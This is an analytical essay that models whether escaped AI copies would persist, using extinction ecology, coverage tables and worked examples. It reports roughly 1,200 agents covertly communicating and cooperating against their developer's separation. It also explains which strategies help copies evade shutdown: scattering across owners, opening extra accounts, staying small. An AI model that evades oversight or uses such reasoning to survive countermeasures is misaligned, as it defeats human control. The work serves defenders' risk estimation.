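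The agents specialised. With 128 agents, they picked reviewers with relevant experience, and with 1,024, several took on merging other agents' work, so the group did not depend on any one of them.

Other tests found much less benefit from adding copies. The Ringelmann effect is people's tendency to contribute less individually as their team grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) looked for the same pattern in AI models. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty copies that debated their answers produced no more variety than one copy. On mathematics problems, thirty copies that each reconsidered only their own answers produced about as much variety as six independent ones, and debate reduced that to 1.8. Among the changes tested, only mixing different models raised the limit on variety.

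These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Copies can divide up the thousands of small jobs involved in rebuilding a large program, but they can't divide up a question with one answer, and they tend to make the same mistake on it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 set-ups on six benchmarks and likewise found that a poor match between the task and the way agents coordinate lowers performance. Identical copies would probably cooperate well at trying many machines but badly at finding an approach that none of them tends to think of.

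Both tendencies appeared in a real incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate in July 2026 and cooperated without permission. Some formed teams with "exact duplicates" working on the same task, while one coordinating agent wrote that there were "too many duplicate efforts".

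Cooperation also makes copies less independent. Zhan and colleagues' agents had no leader, but they shared a file store and a message service. If those had stopped working, the agents could no longer have pooled their work, and even a population above the critical size could have been limited to what its members could do alone.

### Why a steady average can hide extinction

Crawley and Tanaka's equations track only expected numbers, so they cannot distinguish separate losses from shared ones, even though the chance of survival differs greatly between the two.

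Suppose a population starts with 1,000 copies, and in each interval it loses a fifth of its copies and then grows by a quarter. Since 800 × 1.25 = 1,000, its expected size never changes.

If 1,000 copies each have an independent one-fifth chance of ending in each interval, and each survivor has a one-quarter chance of making another copy, random gains and losses largely cancel out. After ten intervals the population will almost certainly have between 800 and 1,200 copies. Any one copy's line has about a 31% chance of lasting that long, and the chance that all 1,000 lines end is negligible.

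If there is instead a one-fifth chance in each interval of losing every copy at once, the chance of surviving ten intervals is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A surviving population will have grown to about 9,300 copies, and 11% of 9,300 gives the same average of 1,000. Starting with a million copies would leave the chance of survival at 11%. In the model of a single founding event, the risk of a shared loss set a fixed upper limit on the chance of success. Here the risk recurs in every interval, so the limit keeps falling, to about 1% after twenty intervals.

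A shared risk is also hard to detect in advance. A third of such populations would grow by 25% in each of the first five intervals, with no losses. An observer who estimated μ from that record would put it at zero.

#### Large shocks that leave survivors

Shared losses can cause this problem without ending every copy. Suppose that each interval has a one-quarter chance of a shock that ends 80% of the copies, and that otherwise none end. The average loss is still a fifth, and the survivors still grow by a quarter. Over four intervals with one shock, growth multiplies the population by 2.44 (1.25 four times) and the shock cuts it to a fifth, leaving 49% of the original number. In the long run the population shrinks by about 16% an interval, and 1,000 copies would typically be gone within about 40 intervals. The average stays at 1,000 only because a few populations have so few shocks that they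 become enormous.

The threshold also rises for the same reason in the cooperative model, where the copies make one attempt together and all benefit or none do. If μ = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, a population of 463 copies shrinks by 10% in four intervals out of five and grows by 40% in the fifth. Over five intervals, the population is multiplied by 0.9^4 × 1.4, or 0.92, a loss of about 8%, although its expected size is constant. To hold steady in the long run, the copies would have to succeed about 24% of the time, which requires about 1,900 copies. The gap would be smaller if attempts were more frequent and each success added fewer copies.

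### How long populations of different sizes last

Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, worked out how the average time to extinction depends on population size. His populations start at a maximum size, K, and grow at a steady average rate whenever they fall below it. He studied individual accidents, shared changes in conditions that raise or lower everyone's chances, and catastrophes that remove a fixed share of the population at random times.

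When individual accidents are the only risk, the average time to extinction grows almost exponentially with K, because these accidents average out in large populations. Under shared changes or catastrophes, it grows only as a power of K. These results require a positive long-run growth rate. Under shared changes, that rate is the average growth rate minus half its variance from one interval to the next. If the long-run rate is negative, the average time to extinction grows only with the logarithm of K under any of these risks.

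The table applies Lande's formulas to an average growth rate of 10% per interval. The two right-hand columns assume that the whole population's growth rate typically varies by about 32 or 63 percentage points between intervals.

| Maximum size | Individual accidents only | Moderate shared swings | Severe shared swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20,000 intervals | 900 intervals | 22 intervals |
| 100 | 210 million | 1,900 | 28 |
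| 1,000 | More than 10^85 | 20,000 | 50 |

A thousand copies that face moderate shared swings last about as long as 50 copies that face only separate accidents. When the shared swings are severe, having twenty times as many copies only about doubles how long they last.

Lande showed that under shared changes, average survival time can rise much faster than in proportion to K if average growth is large compared with its variance. Even a population of modest size can therefore last a long time despite shared shocks. He was partly correcting some ecologists who had made shared risks look too dangerous by concluding that survival time always rises less than in proportion to K. His result counts against treating any shared risk as proof that a thousand copies are worth only one.

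However, his catastrophes always leave some survivors in a large population. If each removes 80% of individuals, a population of 1,000 dies out only after five in a row with no regrowth between them. The effect of a shared loss that ends every copy does not depend on population size. If such a loss has a 20% chance of happening in each interval, the average time to extinction is at most five intervals, whatever K is.

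Wilcox and Elderd (2003) criticised extinction models for treating catastrophes too simply, often as deaths that occur at random intervals. The criticism applies strongly to AI, because people would choose when to act. They might do nothing while a population was small and then use several countermeasures in quick succession, which would leave the population no time to regrow.

### How many copies a countermeasure misses

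A countermeasure with a 99.99% chance of reaching each of 1,000 copies misses at least one about 10% of the time, if the outcomes for different copies are independent. The table compares this with lower chances of reaching each copy.

| Chance of reaching each copy | Average number missed out of 1,000 | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 10% |

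Misses may also be correlated. A search method that finds every copy 99 times in 100 and none the other time has an average coverage of 99%, but it misses copies only 1% of the time. A method that always misses ten of the 1,000 copies because they sit on a network defenders cannot access also has 99% coverage, but it misses copies every time. Two searches with 99% coverage together find 99.99% of copies if their misses are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if the same ten copies are out of reach both times.

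A countermeasure can miss some copies and still eliminate the population, because a missed copy may not found a lasting line. If a countermeasure has an independent 99% chance of removing each of 1,000 copies, and each missed copy has a 5% chance of founding a lasting line, the population has a 39% chance of persisting. The time between searches also matters. Copies that double every day recover from a hundredfold loss in under a week, so the population would keep growing from week to week even if a weekly search removed 99% of them.

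A cooperation threshold would make the defenders' task much easier. If the critical size were 463, removing 54% of 1,000 copies would leave a population that could be expected to shrink without further action. The decline might be slow, though. In the illustrative case with μ = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, 100 remaining copies would decline by only about 2% per interval at first. Defenders could rely on such a threshold only if they knew that copies acting alone could not sustain themselves. The National Academies chapter notes that Allee effects have been hard to document even in living populations, which researchers can observe directly.

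### A procedure for making an estimate

1. Fix the period and say what counts as persistence, for instance at least one copy running after a year without anyone's help. Given unlimited time, any possible invasion eventually happens, as the National Academies chapter points out, so a chance with no period attached means little.
2. Count running copies that could continue alone. Leave out devices that only relay requests to another machine, and files that nobody is running.
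3. List the threats, and ask of each one whether the end of one copy would make the end of others more likely.
4. Choose a formula for each threat, as in the table below.
5. Combine the results separately for each set of circumstances, such as a quick or a slow official response, and then average them according to how likely each set is.

| Kind of threat | Examples | Formula | Effect of adding copies |
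|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | A wiped machine, an unpaid bill | 1 − (1 − p)^N | Each copy adds a separate chance |
| Shared | A provider closes the only account | 1 − c | None |
| Partly shared | A search that misses some copies, slow or quick responses by hosting companies | Average over the possible circumstances | Large at first, then smaller |

For one set of circumstances, the chance of persistence is

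(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − (1 − v) × p)^N)

Here c is the chance that a shared loss ends every copy during the period. The chance that a countermeasure stops a given copy is v, which is lower if some copies are escape variants. The chance that a copy it does not stop leaves a line that survives separate losses for the rest of the period is p. The formula assumes that the countermeasure comes early and that the events behind c, v and p are independent within each set of circumstances. Two threats with a common cause, such as a police operation that both closes accounts and seizes machines, belong in the same set.

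N affects more than the exponent. A large group may be more visible, which raises c and v, while cooperation may raise p. Increasing N while keeping c, v and p at their small-group values will therefore give a misleading estimate.

Someone may also start new copies after the first group has gone. The review *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions* describes how a "continuing rain of propagules" can restore lost genetic variety. Repeated releases of AI copies could similarly supply new models, and each release needs its own term in the estimate. In the soil bacteria study, *Translating macroecological models to predict microbial establishment probability*, the number of bacteria in a release mattered only at very low doses, while extra releases raised the chance of establishment up to about the fifth release.

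### A thousand copies on one account

The inputs in this example and the next are invented to show the method. Suppose 1,000 copies run on machines that one customer rents from one cloud provider. Each month, there is a 30% chance that the provider closes the account, which ends every copy. Without a closure, each copy has a 5% chance of leaving a line of copies that lasts the year. No other countermeasure is in use.

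The account has a 0.7^12, or 1.4%, chance of staying open all year. If it does, at least one line from the 1,000 copies would almost certainly last, so the chance of persistence is also 1.4%. The chance would be the same to one decimal place with a hundred copies or a million. About 20 independent founders would have the same chance of persistence as the 1,000 copies.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how often the provider closes accounts. If the monthly chance of closure were 20% instead of 30%, the chance of persistence would rise to about 7%. A smaller group might do better than a large one if it attracted less attention. Ten copies facing a 10% monthly chance of closure would have about an 11% chance of persisting.

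If copies could open new accounts, the forecaster should count each account as a separate founder, because closing one would leave the others running. With a 30% monthly chance of closure, the number of accounts would grow on average if each surviving account had more than a 43% chance of opening a new one each month. But if the provider recognised that all the accounts belonged to one customer, it could close them together, and the group would again be close to one founder.

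### A thousand copies on scattered machines

Now suppose that 1,000 copies hold their own weights on machines with different owners. The estimate should allow for an unnoticed common dependence, such as a shared source of updates, and for uncertainty about how well people would respond. Suppose there are three possible circumstances, again with invented inputs:

- A weak response, with a 50% chance, in which the countermeasure stops each copy with chance 90%.
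- An organised response, with a 40% chance, in which the figure is 99.9%.
- A hidden common dependence, with a 10% chance, through which defenders end every copy.

Each copy that escapes has a 5% chance of leaving a line that lasts the year. With 1,000 copies, the chance of persistence is about 99% under the weak response, 5% under the organised response and zero with the common dependence. The weighted average of these three chances is 52%.

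| Copies | One account | Scattered machines | Scattered machines, treating all copies as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 20% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 52% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 66% | Over 99.99% |

Treating all the copies as independent introduces little error for groups of up to about a hundred. For 1,000 copies, it gives a 92% chance of persistence instead of 52%, because it ignores the circumstances that all the copies share. By the 52% estimate, the 1,000 scattered copies are equivalent to about 290 independent founders. That is about fifteen times the equivalent number for the group on one account, and each of the 290 founders also has a better chance of persisting.

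The two most important inputs are the chance of a weak response, which largely determines the result at 1,000 copies, and the 10% chance of a common dependence, which caps the chance of persistence at 90% however many copies there are. The number of copies matters much less, because multiplying it by ten adds only 14 percentage points.

### Measurements that could replace the invented inputs

Researchers could estimate p by releasing copies into an isolated network with realistic failures, such as reboots and expired logins, and recording which lines were still running at the end. They would also need to log when and why each copy stopped. If several copies often stopped within minutes of each other, the losses had a common cause, even if nobody had identified it.

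Hosting companies' records could be used to estimate c for rented machines. The useful figures are how long accounts that break the rules stay open, whether companies close larger accounts sooner, and how often they close several linked accounts at once. The records would mostly concern spammers and fraudsters, who may be easier or harder to spot than AI copies.

Coverage is difficult to measure because defenders don't know how many copies they missed. An exercise with a known number of hidden, harmless copies could solve this. For a real population, defenders could borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams search separately, one finds 80 copies, the other finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's copies, so its 60 are probably about 60% of the total, which gives an estimate of 100. Together the teams found 92, so about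 eight remain. This works only if the teams' misses are unrelated. If some copies are hard for both teams to find, the true number will be larger than the estimate. Internet providers might be a good choice for the second team because they can see different traces from those on infected machines.

To estimate β, Crawley and Tanaka propose "ecological red teaming", or testing in controlled environments how a group's ability to acquire resources changes with its size. They also propose that developers gradually increase the number of agents they deploy and repeat the tests with each new model, since a more capable model could have a lower threshold. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16.
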